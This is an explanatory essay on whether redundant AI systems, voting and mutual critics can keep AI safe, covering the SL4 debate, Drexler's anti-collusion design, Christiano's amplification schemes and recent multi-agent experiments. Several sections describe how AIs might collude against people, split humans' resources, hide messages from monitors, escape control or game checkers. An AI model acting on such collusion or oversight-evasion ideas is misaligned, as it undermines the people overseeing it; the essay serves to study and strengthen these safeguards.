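An agent that is slow to question its own assumptions could rely on other agents to question them. Mark Waser proposed something like this in May 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology and its risks. Waser imagined a "Friendly" AI, the list's term for an AI whose goals are good for people, that tests and adopts what looks like an improvement to its goals. Circumstances then change unexpectedly, and the new goals are about to make the AI do something catastrophic. Three other Friendly AIs, which are in close contact with the first but never adopted the change, see the danger and outvote the first AI. Since it is still mostly Friendly and has only made a mistake, it undoes the change.

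Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation that later became MIRI, saw nothing to gain from having more than one AI. Waser wrote to him, objecting that good engineering often calls for redundancy and that "a single point of failure is A REALLY BAD IDEA". Yudkowsky (2004) replied in *Re: One or more AIs??* by posting a private letter written the year before to Eric Drexler, an engineer who would later argue the opposite case at length.

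### One messenger with spare parts

In the letter, Yudkowsky compares AIs to human messengers. A messenger has several parts, such as knees, a heart and a stomach, and if any of them fails, the message doesn't arrive, so people learn never to send an urgent message with just one messenger. Yudkowsky then imagines messengers who can merge into a single runner with two of every part, who fails only if both copies of the same part fail.

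Suppose each messenger has three parts, and each part fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the others:

- One runner gets through if all three parts work, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729.
- Two separate runners fail only if both of them break down, so the message arrives with probability 1 − 0.271² = 0.927.
- In the merged runner, both copies of a part fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01, so the message arrives with probability 0.99³ = 0.970.

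The merged runner does better when the two messengers would have failed in different parts. If one has a heart attack and the other's knees give out, neither arrives, but the merged runner still has a working heart and working knees. Anything that stops the merged runner would also have stopped both separate ones, so merging them can't make things worse. Lyons and Vanderkulk's advice to vote on small parts of a computer relies on the same arithmetic.

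Yudkowsky also thought the merged pair would probably be much more reliable than a dozen separate runners. This isn't true with three parts, because even three separate runners get the message through 98.0 percent of the time. If each part fails 10 percent of the time, the merged pair overtakes a dozen separate runners only when each runner has at least 19 parts. With 30 parts, the merged pair succeeds 74 percent of the time and the dozen only 41 percent. The claim is therefore reasonable for complicated systems, where each separate copy is likely to have something wrong with it.

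The example leaves out the mechanism that joins the two runners. If that mechanism has no backup and fails more than 4.5 percent of the time, the two separate runners do better. This is the single point of failure that worried Waser. A failed knee is also easy to detect, whereas the AI in Waser's story thinks its faulty goals are an improvement. To catch the mistake, a merged AI would need a second, separate set of goals that could overrule the first.

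Waser had already argued that an AI divided up this thoroughly should count as several AIs, and that if its parts aren't separate enough to count as several, they aren't separate enough to prevent the accident. Yudkowsky didn't answer this point directly, citing lack of time, and warned Waser that he would already have considered most such suggestions. They disagreed less about reliability than it seemed, since both could accept duplicated parts that fail separately. Whether the result is called one AI or four matters less than whether the part that judges the goals is duplicated.

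### A bargain that leaves people out

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that cares only about paperclips and another about as powerful that cares only about staples may prefer dividing the solar system between them to fighting over it. That agreement doesn't protect people, because both AIs gain by also dividing up whatever people were using.

Suppose two AIs each hold 45 of 100 units of resources, and people hold the other 10 but can't defend them. If the AIs fight, each has an even chance of winning everything, but the war destroys 20 units.

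| What the AIs do | Each AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 40 on average | 0 |
| Make peace and leave people alone | 45 | 10 |
| Make peace and divide people's share | 50 | 0 |

Both AIs do best under the agreement that leaves people with nothing.

People sometimes extend a peace agreement to those too weak to demand it. Yudkowsky attributes this to an instinct for fairness that, like the taste for sugar and fat, evolved because it helped our ancestors and persists even where it brings us no advantage. An AI that works out what to do from its goals alone has no such instinct. This weakens Waser's appeal to human history, because checks and balances among people may work by bringing out a fairness they already have.

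Yudkowsky also considered whether people could threaten the two AIs into treating them as equals. He argued that any such threat would work just as well against a single AI that wanted both paperclips and staples. He concluded that getting AIs to treat people well is much the same problem with a thousand AIs as with one.

This is a good argument about AIs that don't care about people, but the four AIs in Waser's story all care about them. So the three that vote have a reason to object to a catastrophe, and the first has a reason to listen. Yudkowsky was asking how to get a well-meaning AI in the first place, whereas Waser was asking how to catch its mistakes.

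Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the list, had suggested in January 2004 that building many AIs might help with that too. He thought it might be much easier to build an AI with a 20 percent or even a 1 percent chance of being Friendly than one with a 99.99 percent chance, in which case it would make sense to build many and spread them out across space. If ten AIs each had an independent 20 percent chance, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one was Friendly. But one Friendly AI is enough only if it can protect people from any that aren't.

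In *Re: Dispersing AIs throughout the universe* (2004), Yudkowsky doubted that the easier kind of AI exists. He compared it to a program with a 1 percent chance of being a spreadsheet. A program has even that small a chance only if its author has already solved most of the problem, so writing a hundred random programs won't produce a spreadsheet. On this view, ten attempts by people who don't know how to make a Friendly AI would probably all fail for the same reason.

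### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

Yudkowsky has also put the argument as a rule that if you don't know how to do something safely with one AI, you shouldn't imagine that you can do it safely with two or more. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has also proposed a scheme in which agents vote, called this view an important mistake in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). *Collusion is a major concern* defines collusion as several agents coordinating to get around rewards that were meant to set them against each other, and calls it probably the most principled reason to doubt schemes with several agents.

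Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that designers can prevent collusion between AI systems. He considered "oracles", AI systems that answer questions, and assumed that they might be far more capable than people and have reasons to deceive them. He wanted to get trustworthy answers from a group of systems that nobody trusts individually. He listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and pointed out that designers often have practical reasons to choose the conditions that make it harder anyway. He added one of the conditions, about communication, in a later version.

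| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | How designers can arrange this |
|---|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many | Have several systems propose competing answers |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Use several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict | Reward critics for finding faults in the proposals |
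| They can communicate freely | Information flows through only a few channels | Connect only the systems that need to exchange information |
| They interact repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone and most actions are hidden | Use fixed models that keep no memory between questions |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of the situation | Give each system only the information its task requires |

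For the file store, one model could list the files to delete, and several critic models could be trained to find files that shouldn't be on the list. A human or a simple program would hold back any deletion that a critic objected to. This is stricter than a majority vote, since one honest critic is enough to block a bad deletion.

Suppose each critic lets a deceptive proposal through 20 percent of the time. If five critics decide independently, the probability that all five let it through is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If the five are copies that always make the same decision, the probability is still 20 percent. Drexler's argument therefore depends more on how different the critics are than on how many there are.

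Drexler also considered a worst case in which very capable systems infer, without communicating, that others like them must exist, and decide to cooperate with them. He argued that such systems would also infer that some of the others are unlike them, know different things and have the job of catching them. He thought they would then conclude that deception was too risky.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler applies the idea to large projects. Some AI systems compete to propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out separate steps, while other systems monitor the work and report to people. Drexler traces the idea to a conversation around 1990 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who urged him to publish it.

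Leaving the choice to people helps only if they can use the advice. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* illustrates how they might do so with an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child can't judge the candidates directly, but might get them to criticise each other and then need to check only some basic facts.

### Why critics expect the AIs to cooperate anyway

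In an example from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an AI that secretly wants staples designs microscopic machines, and a second AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs for danger. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design. People can't join the bargain because they can't reason reliably about either AI's code. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligent AIs with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

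*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, expresses the hope that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises the worry that AIs might respect such checks among themselves and still act towards people like an unrestrained government.

Drexler published his argument again in 2022, and Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below it. He wrote that if twenty entities much smarter than you would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think you can arrange things so that they don't. Drexler answered that ruling out a promising approach takes something close to a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an arrangement that fails to prevent it doesn't refute him. That reasoning is fair, but it doesn't establish how likely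 a developer's particular arrangement is to work.

Some commenters thought that AIs with different goals would be natural enemies, since only one can end up controlling everything. Others replied that even rivals can gain by cooperating first. Suppose each AI scores 1 if it ends up in control and 0 otherwise. If the two join forces against people and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5. If they don't and people switch both off, each gets 0. Cooperation has no benefit only if their goals are exact opposites, so that each scores −1 when the other wins. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as being switched off. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build AIs with exactly opposite goals using current methods, though another commenter thought it would be easy to train one AI to minimise what another maximises.

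The same commenter argued that bargaining could also favour people. Suppose one AI wants to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wants to preserve them and increase that capacity. A natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave their capacity for pleasure unchanged. If several AIs are partly aligned and their faults differ, a coalition might treat people better than any one of them would. Waser's idea is similar but uses a vote instead of bargaining.

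Copies of one model are a harder case, because they may have no reason to act against each other. Drexler accepted that copies will give the same deceptive answer to the same question, and that designers should often count them as a single source of information. He thought some precautions would still work, such as denying copies a shared clock so that they can't synchronize their actions, or rerunning one from a saved state to see how it behaves in other circumstances.

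Yudkowsky conceded that he could believe fairly weak AIs produced by current training methods would fail to cooperate, but he asked what people would do with them that would stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler's answer was to use them for engineering, planning and mock attacks to build strong defences before the stronger AIs arrive.

Yudkowsky preferred a single AI that works on one narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. AIs that watch each other for deception have to understand deception and other minds, and he would rather not build an AI with those skills. In his view, people should shut down the whole line of research when the alarm goes off. If they stopped only that train of thought and let the AI continue, a later train of thought would eventually get past the alarm. Yudkowsky was recommending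 an interrupt trigger instead of redundancy, though he didn't expect either to be enough.

*Godzilla Strategies* calls plans in which one AI oversees another "Godzilla strategies", after a joke about asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan.

### Whether collusion needs exotic reasoning

Many people find arguments about AIs that read each other's code far-fetched. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* tries to avoid them by using an analogy. Two rival colonial powers arrive in a tribe's territory, and each hates the other far more than it dislikes the tribe. A clever member of the tribe tries to play them off against each other. But the powers talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe, and they understand each other better. By the time an answer to the tribe's offer is due, the powers have found out about it, made counter-offers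 and settled on a deal at the tribe's expense. They can do this without being loyal to each other because they have more chances to negotiate.

This version is easier to believe than the one about code, but it threatens Drexler's design less. The colonial powers can meet as often as they like, while Drexler would keep most of the systems apart and use models that remember nothing from one question to the next. The essay's answer is that superintelligent AIs could hide messages in ordinary text, too subtly for people to notice.

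Designers can't close every channel, because a critic has to read the proposal it criticises, so the proposer can always send it something. A critic without memory can't negotiate over several rounds or check later whether the proposer kept a promise, so it can only make deals that it can verify from a single message. Yudkowsky's example of the verifiable commitment is meant to be such a deal. That makes it a more serious objection to Drexler than the example of the colonial powers, but it also assumes much more about what the AIs can do.

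### A model of AIs restraining each other

None of these arguments shows how many AIs would be enough. *“Redundant” AI alignment* offers a simple mathematical model. It assumes that developers already know how to make an AI look after a particular person's interests. They create n AIs, each serving different people, and hope that if one goes out of control, the others will shut it down. Each AI has a capability, x, drawn at random from the same distribution, and a probability p(x) of going out of control. If one does, the others can stop it if their combined strength is greater than x, and a catastrophe happens if they can't.

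The result depends on how the strengths of the other AIs combine. In the first case, they can't help each other, so their combined strength is that of the most capable one. Only the most capable AI overall can then escape, and the probability of a catastrophe is the probability that this AI goes out of control. If every AI is equally likely to go out of control, adding more doesn't change the risk. If more capable AIs are more likely to do so, adding more raises the risk, because the most capable AI in a large group is usually more capable than the one in a small group.

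For example, suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and p(x) = 0.1x, so that the most capable AI possible has a 10 percent chance of going out of control. The most capable of n AIs has an average capability of n/(n + 1), so the probability of a catastrophe is 0.1 × n/(n + 1), which is 5 percent with one AI and 8 percent with four.

In the second case, the others pool their abilities perfectly, so the most capable AI can escape only if its capability exceeds the sum of theirs. For an AI of capability x, the chance that the capabilities of the other n − 1 add up to less than x is xⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Averaging over x gives 1/n!, and since any of the n AIs could be the one that exceeds the rest combined, the overall chance is n × 1/n! = 1/(n − 1)!. In this example, the probability of a catastrophe is the figure from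 the first case multiplied by that chance.

| Number of AIs | Catastrophe if the others can't combine | Catastrophe if the others pool their abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.00003% |

Two AIs are riskier than one in both columns, because a single guard has no other guard to combine with. With more than two AIs, pooling reduces the risk very quickly.

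Real AIs would probably fall between these cases, so the model includes a cost of working together. If M AIs cooperate, their total strength is divided by Mᶜ. When c is 0.5, four equally capable AIs have the combined strength of two, and when c is 1 or more, cooperation gives no advantage. The model also includes a factor for escape being easier than capture, since an AI that wants to escape can hide its intentions and wait for a good moment.

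The simulations assume that p averages 5 percent, that c is anywhere between 0 and 1, and that escape is usually easier than capture. They also assume that improvements multiply an AI's capability, which makes the gaps between AIs widen over time. Early on, an AI one standard deviation above the median is about 2.7 times as capable as the median AI. With ten AIs at that stage, the probability of a catastrophe is 15 percent or less in 95 percent of the simulated cases, and with 200 it is almost always below 1 percent. Later, an AI one standard deviation above the median is about 24 times as capable as the median AI, and the probability of a catastrophe is still quite likely to exceed 10 percent even with 200 AIs. The author recommends redundancy as a precaution while superhuman AI is new, but expects it to become less effective, perhaps quickly.

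These percentages depend on guesses about the inputs, as the author acknowledges. The more important limitation is that the second case counts every other AI's strength towards stopping the one that has gone out of control. The calculation leaves out the possibility, which the author mentions, that AIs going out of control might hide it and help each other. If they did, the pooling that makes the right-hand column fall so quickly would help the AIs that had gone out of control. The calculation also assumes that each AI's capability, and whether it goes out of control, are independent of the other AIs. A common-mode failure, such as one flaw in training that affects all ten AIs, would keep the risk close to that of a single AI.

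Waser's argument and the model both depend on most of the AIs still wanting to protect people when one goes wrong. If so, the others have a reason to stop it, and the remaining questions are whether they notice in time and are strong enough. Yudkowsky assumes that developers who can't make one AI care about people can't make any of them care, so none of the AIs has a reason to object. Drexler accepts that the AIs may not care and relies on their designers to keep them from making a deal with each other. His case depends on people being able to control what each AI knows, whom it can communicate with and what it gains by exposing the others, even when the AIs are much more capable than their designers.

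## Voting among agents when there is no single right answer

In Waser's story, the AIs vote on whether to keep or undo the change to the first AI's goals. But many of an agent's decisions have more than one good answer. If the company wants to reorganise its file store, sorting the files by client, year or department could all be fine, and three sensible agents might each propose a different scheme. There would then be no majority, even though nothing has gone wrong.

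Paul Christiano took up this problem in 2016 under the name reliability amplification, which means combining agents that usually behave acceptably into a group that does so much more often. He needed it for a plan to build a capable AI in stages. At each stage, many copies of a weak agent would work together on problems too hard for one of them, and developers would then train a new agent to match the group. Christiano calls the teamwork capability amplification. Its weakness is that one bad decision can ruin the group's result. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of agents that each misbehave 1 percent of the time. A result that depends on ten of their decisions goes wrong 9.6 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A second stage that combines ten of those results fails 63 percent of the time, and a third almost always fails.

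### Three agents and an approval vote

Christiano's procedure for a single decision has five steps:

1. Draw three agents from the same source, such as three runs of one model.
2. Let them discuss the problem for a while.
3. Have each agent propose an action.
4. Have each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
5. Take the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

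Suppose each of three agents has a probability e of being bad, independently of the others. If all three are good, the group does something acceptable. If two or more are bad, the group probably fails. This happens with probability 3e² − 2e³, the same formula as for a majority of three computations. It is far more common for exactly one agent to be bad, which happens with probability 3e(1 − e)².

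Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal in the Alignment Newsletter, calculates that in that case the vote helps only if it selects a good proposal more than two-thirds of the time when one of the three proposals is bad. If the group picks at random, it picks the bad one a third of the time. The chance of failure is then about 3e × 1/3 = e, the same as for one agent.

With e at 1 percent, and assuming that two bad agents always get their way, the results are:

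| How often the bad proposal wins when one agent in three is bad | How often the group fails |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 33% | 1.0% |
| Always | 3.0% |

Only the first row cuts the failure rate from e to something like e². That requires the two good agents to recognise each other's proposals as good every time, which Christiano didn't expect. He hoped they would do somewhat better than chance, and that repeating the procedure with groups of three in place of single agents would produce a large improvement. If the bad proposal wins 10 percent of the time at every level, five levels bring the failure rate down from 1 percent to about 0.003 percent using 243 agents, while in the best case nine agents would achieve a lower rate.

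The outcome in the last row could occur if the two good agents approve all three proposals out of politeness while the bad agent approves only its own. The bad proposal then wins with three votes to two for each of the others, and the group fails three times as often as a single agent would.

### Why copying the methods of reliable computers isn't enough

Ordinary redundant computing relies on each problem having one correct answer, which every working computer will give. Christiano gives an example where this fails. An agent picks at random from 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. About 97 percent of the time, three such agents give three different answers. When two do match, their shared answer still has a 1 percent chance of being the bad one. Unless the agents can discuss their answers and settle on one, the failure rate stays at 1 percent however many of them vote. If there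 were only one good answer, and each agent picked it 99 percent of the time, a vote among three would cut the failure rate to 0.03 percent.

The procedure also needs agents of similar ability. Christiano doubts that any scheme could help if the agents were friendly humans, with a small chance that one was instead a malicious superintelligence. Two humans probably couldn't match it in a discussion. Even if they rejected its proposal, its vote could still decide which of theirs won. Suppose each good agent's proposal has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that neither good agent notices. Choosing between the two proposals at random would select a flawed one 1 percent of the time. A bad agent that can spot the flaws and break the tie can get a flawed proposal chosen whenever there is one, about 2 percent of the time. Good agents can prevent this only if they're capable enough to tell which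 proposal is better.

A developer who mixes models from different companies to avoid shared mistakes may make this problem worse, because those models may not have similar abilities, as three runs of one model do.

Finally, a computer with two backups does the same work it would have done alone, but Christiano's agents have to argue and criticise each other's proposals within the same time limit, so they have less time to think about their own. He wasn't sure designers could make up for this loss.

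### Carrying out a plan together

The company could hold a new vote for every action, but that works badly when the actions are part of a plan. Suppose each of the three agents has a complete scheme for sorting the files. The first proposes moving the first file into a folder for its client, the second into one for its year, and the third into one for its department. If the first agent wins the vote, only that agent has the full plan for the remaining files. The other two can't take over if it fails, so the group has lost its redundancy after one step. If they keep voting for their own schemes instead, the store may end up sorted partly by client and partly by year.

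Christiano's solution is for the agents to develop a "consensus" version of whatever a single agent would have kept in its head. For the file store, this might be a written scheme that covers every type of file and explains the difficult choices, so that any of the three agents could continue from it. It would also be enough for each pair of agents to share such a plan, as long as the third could judge between them if one failed later.

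The shared plan also has many acceptable versions, so the agents have to negotiate it first. All three agents rely on the plan, so if a bad agent gets a harmful rule into it, such as one that puts personnel records where everyone can read them, the good agents may carry out that rule.

### When the gain in reliability is worth the loss in capability

Voting makes the group more reliable but less capable, since its members spend time arguing. Capability amplification has the opposite effect, so Christiano wanted to alternate the two to increase both reliability and capability overall.

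Let each round of voting divide the failure rate by R and cost Δ units of capability. Let each round of capability amplification multiply the failure rate by R′ and add Δ′ units. If the developers run a rounds of capability amplification and b rounds of voting, they need two things:

- More capability overall, so aΔ′ > bΔ.
- Fewer failures overall, so b log R > a log R′.

Both are possible only if

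Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the capability gained for each unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability given up to restore that unit.

For example, suppose combining ten decisions adds 5 units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while each round of voting removes 1 unit. If a lone bad agent wins 10 percent of votes, each round divides the failure rate by about 3.3. Two rounds more than offset the tenfold increase, and the developers keep 3 of the 5 units. If it wins 30 percent of votes, each round divides the failure rate by only about 1.1. The developers would then need 22 rounds and about 31 billion agents, and they would lose far more capability than they had gained.

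A net gain is much easier to achieve in the best case, because squaring a small enough failure rate lowers it by more than a fixed multiplier raises it. Suppose one vote reduces the failure rate from e to 3e², and recovering the lost capability multiplies failures by 1,000. Voting still reduces failures overall as long as e is below about one in 3,000.

Christiano thought the condition was quite plausible but not certain. He also noted that the training's supervisors and methods limit how reliable the result can be.

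### Questions that most of the agents get wrong

Shah's main objection is that the procedure assumes the agents are unlikely to fail on any given question. If they usually fail, voting makes errors more likely. On a question with two possible answers, one vote among three agents raises a 60 percent error rate to 64.8 percent, and further rounds of voting in groups of three raise it to 72 percent, then 80, then 90.

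Voting can reduce an agent's average error rate while making it less accurate on the questions where it errs most. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of error on each of 90 questions and a 60 percent chance on each of another 10. It gets 10.5 wrong on average, while a majority vote among three such agents gets about 7.1 wrong if their errors are independent. But on the 10 hard questions, expected errors rise from 6 to about 6.5, and an attacker who knew which questions these were would ask only those.

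*SafeLawBench* (2025), a set of questions on law and safety, gives some idea of how this works for language models. Letting each model answer repeatedly and taking its most common answer raised the average score of 18 of the 20 models tested, all of which scored above 49 percent. One weak model, Vicuna-13B, did slightly worse. Because these are averages, the stronger models may still have done worse on their hardest questions.

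Christiano replies that reliability amplification is for failures that occur at random, whatever the question. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In a large group of his copies, two would be unlikely to feel it on the same day. But if a clever argument could persuade one copy to sabotage the group's work, it would probably persuade ten. He calls such an input an attack, and proposes a separate procedure, security amplification, to make attacks harder to find.

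Shah wondered why an agent would fail at random, regardless of its input. Language models' failures are partly random and partly dependent on the input, since runs of the same prompt differ but some prompts produce bad answers much more often than others.

Security amplification is meant to make a reliable attack work only occasionally. One method is to break a request into pieces so that no agent sees all of it. Another, in Shah's summary, is to write a question in many ways and pick one at random. If one wording in twenty triggers the failure, an attack that always worked now works 5 percent of the time. If three agents each pick a wording at random, a vote could in the best case reduce that to 0.7 percent.

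Breaking up requests lowers the quality of the work. For example, an agent will translate a sentence less well if it can't see all of it. Christiano later added that his main method for breaking requests up couldn't work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

Neither procedure deals with a group that goes wrong while every member behaves well. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky compares such a group to good people who each carry out one small step of a computation that none of them understands. Their goodness doesn't affect what the computation does. In the file store, a hundred agents might each approve one harmless change to a folder's read permissions, and together the changes might expose the personnel records. Voting on each change wouldn't help, since all three voters would be right to approve it.

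Christiano agreed that good parts can add up to a bad whole. He argued that this comes from particular kinds of optimisation, which designers could try to avoid when they combine the agents. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can break difficult thinking into parts, and suggested testing that on simple tasks.

### Tests with language models

Several experiments have tested parts of Christiano's procedure, but no one appears to have tested all of it with one bad agent among three. The closest experiment is in *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), where three copies of Llama 3, each playing a different expert, discussed a question and then chose an answer by one of seven methods, including approval voting.

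Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59 percent of cases, because the agents often approved every answer, which tied the vote. Christiano's procedure would break the tie at random, so voting would gain nothing. A bad agent that approved only its own answer would have won those votes. Giving each agent a single vote, or making it rank the answers, usually led to a decision.

Discussion didn't help much either. On one set of questions, Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly as the agents talked for more rounds before voting. Having each agent draft an answer before seeing the others' improved results by up to 3.3 percent. These results come from older, fairly weak models. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, models with about 8 billion parameters did better by voting, because in discussion they tended to adopt the first or dominant argument even when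 it was wrong. Models with 30 billion or more generally did better by negotiating a shared conclusion. The result for larger models favours Christiano's approach, which needs agents that can negotiate without giving in too easily.

AI agents can fail to agree even when they have no stake in the answer, which should be the easiest case. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested this by asking groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, built on two small Qwen3 models, to settle on a number. The groups often failed even when every agent was cooperating, and larger groups did worse. Adding a single faulty agent made the success rate collapse.

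*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested a bad agent in discussions between more capable models. The researchers gave one agent false claims about a news article and gave the others true but partial information from it. After the discussion, 58.9 percent of the groups' final outputs contained some of the false claims. GPT-4.1, the model behind the agents, could identify every false claim when it had the whole article. Christiano's agents would all have the same information, so they should be harder to fool. But if a lone bad agent misled the others nearly that often, three agents would be less safe than one.

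### Asking only whether an answer is acceptable

Agents that can recognise an acceptable answer don't have to agree on the best one. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), Watts and Sokol have one model write an answer and several others vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the first model writes a new answer, and this repeats until one passes. The method can be used even when thousands of different answers are acceptable, because the voters never have to choose between them.

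The paper tested this on two tasks with old models. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave in 62 percent of the time. In the second, a user tried to trick a customer-service bot into revealing a password, and succeeded 22 percent of the time. With six checkers, the failure rates fell to 15.6 and 3.2 percent. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its predictions match its formulas only if three were enough. Each accepted answer to the maths problem cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

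The maths result is relevant to Shah's objection because the model was usually wrong. If it had given the same wrong answer every time it erred, a majority vote among three attempts would have raised the failure rate from 62 to about 68 percent. Checking reduced the failure rate, probably in part because the checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, not the user's insistence. Like security amplification, this setup kept the attack away from the agents judging the answer.

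Watts and Sokol proved that adding checkers can make failures arbitrarily rare, with the failure rate falling exponentially as the resources used increase. But this holds only if there is a safe answer that a checker is more likely to approve than any unsafe one. Nobody can check this for every possible answer, and a capable agent that wanted to cause harm would look for the unsafe answer that checkers were most likely to approve.

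Some harmful outputs may be impossible to recognise by inspection, such as an image with a secret message hidden in it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare how likely several models are to produce an output, instead of asking whether it looks safe. Their method picks one model at random and has it write an output. If the developers think that at least s of the models are safe, it accepts the output with probability

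(the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) ÷ (the average of all the models' probabilities).

If the method rejects the output, it tries again, up to R times. If it rejects every output, it gives no answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even though nobody knows which models those are.

Suppose two safe models each choose evenly among Christiano's 99 good answers, while a third always gives the bad one. A vote that requires matching answers would nearly always fail to find a majority. With s = 2, consensus sampling never accepts the bad answer, because both safe models give it a probability of zero. It accepts a good answer on half of its tries, so five tries produce an answer 97 percent of the time. But it doesn't help in Christiano's original example, where every agent has a 1 percent chance of giving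 the bad answer. The failure rate stays at 1 percent because every model gives the bad answer the same probability.

In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It gave no answer for 37 percent of the prompts when allowed one try, and answered all of them when allowed four. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by excluding models that seem unsafe for a particular task.

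The method works only if the safe models are fairly likely to produce the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that this overlap can shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, since two safe models rarely write the same long text. The overlap is large when the models decide whether to delete a file, but almost zero when they write a plan for the whole store. The company could have the models choose a folder for one file at a time from a fixed list, but the models would then need a shared plan to keep their choices consistent.

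## Whether redundant agents fail independently

Most of the calculations in favour of voting so far assume that agents make mistakes independently. Real agents fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. In the 1980s, engineers began measuring how independent failures are, using programs that people had written.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming applies redundancy to software. Several programmers each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The system then runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority output. Its advocates expected the versions to contain different mistakes, an assumption that Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, called its "fundamental conjecture". Some thought voting would reduce the testing each version needed, and someone suggested buying versions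 by mail order from hobbyists. The Airbus A310 already used two separate programs to control its slats and flaps.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the conjecture in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar reflections, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program they trusted.

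Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

Voting still cut failures by a factor of about 17. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives average failure rates that work out to 700 per million inputs for single versions and 40 for voting groups of three. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on at most 1.5 inputs per million (3e², with e = 0.0007), a reduction by a factor of more than 450.

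Avizienis and his former students blamed the student programmers' casual methods and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. They also doubted that more testing would help, since people who write tests are likely to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson with 20 programs, using a development method close to the one the critics recommended.

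Many of the mistakes that coincided were different mistakes. Some were in unrelated parts of the programs but affected the same inputs. This can happen whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers never communicate. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each program fails on a random half of those, and no program fails on anything else. Each program then fails 0.5 percent of the time. Two programs fail together 0.25 percent of the time, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

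A million inputs were enough to refute independence in this case. Confirming independence for a safety-critical system would be much harder, because its failures have to be so rare that testers would almost never see one, let alone two together. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to take it for granted.

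### The same experiment with coding agents

Having coding agents write 27 programs costs much less than hiring 27 programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave agents the 1986 specification word for word. Their 69 attempts used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 screening tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times.

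At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The Python, Rust and Pascal groups each had 419 such inputs when counted separately, so changing the language didn't remove the problem.

Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, the points fit, but a program with this mistake outputs that they don't.

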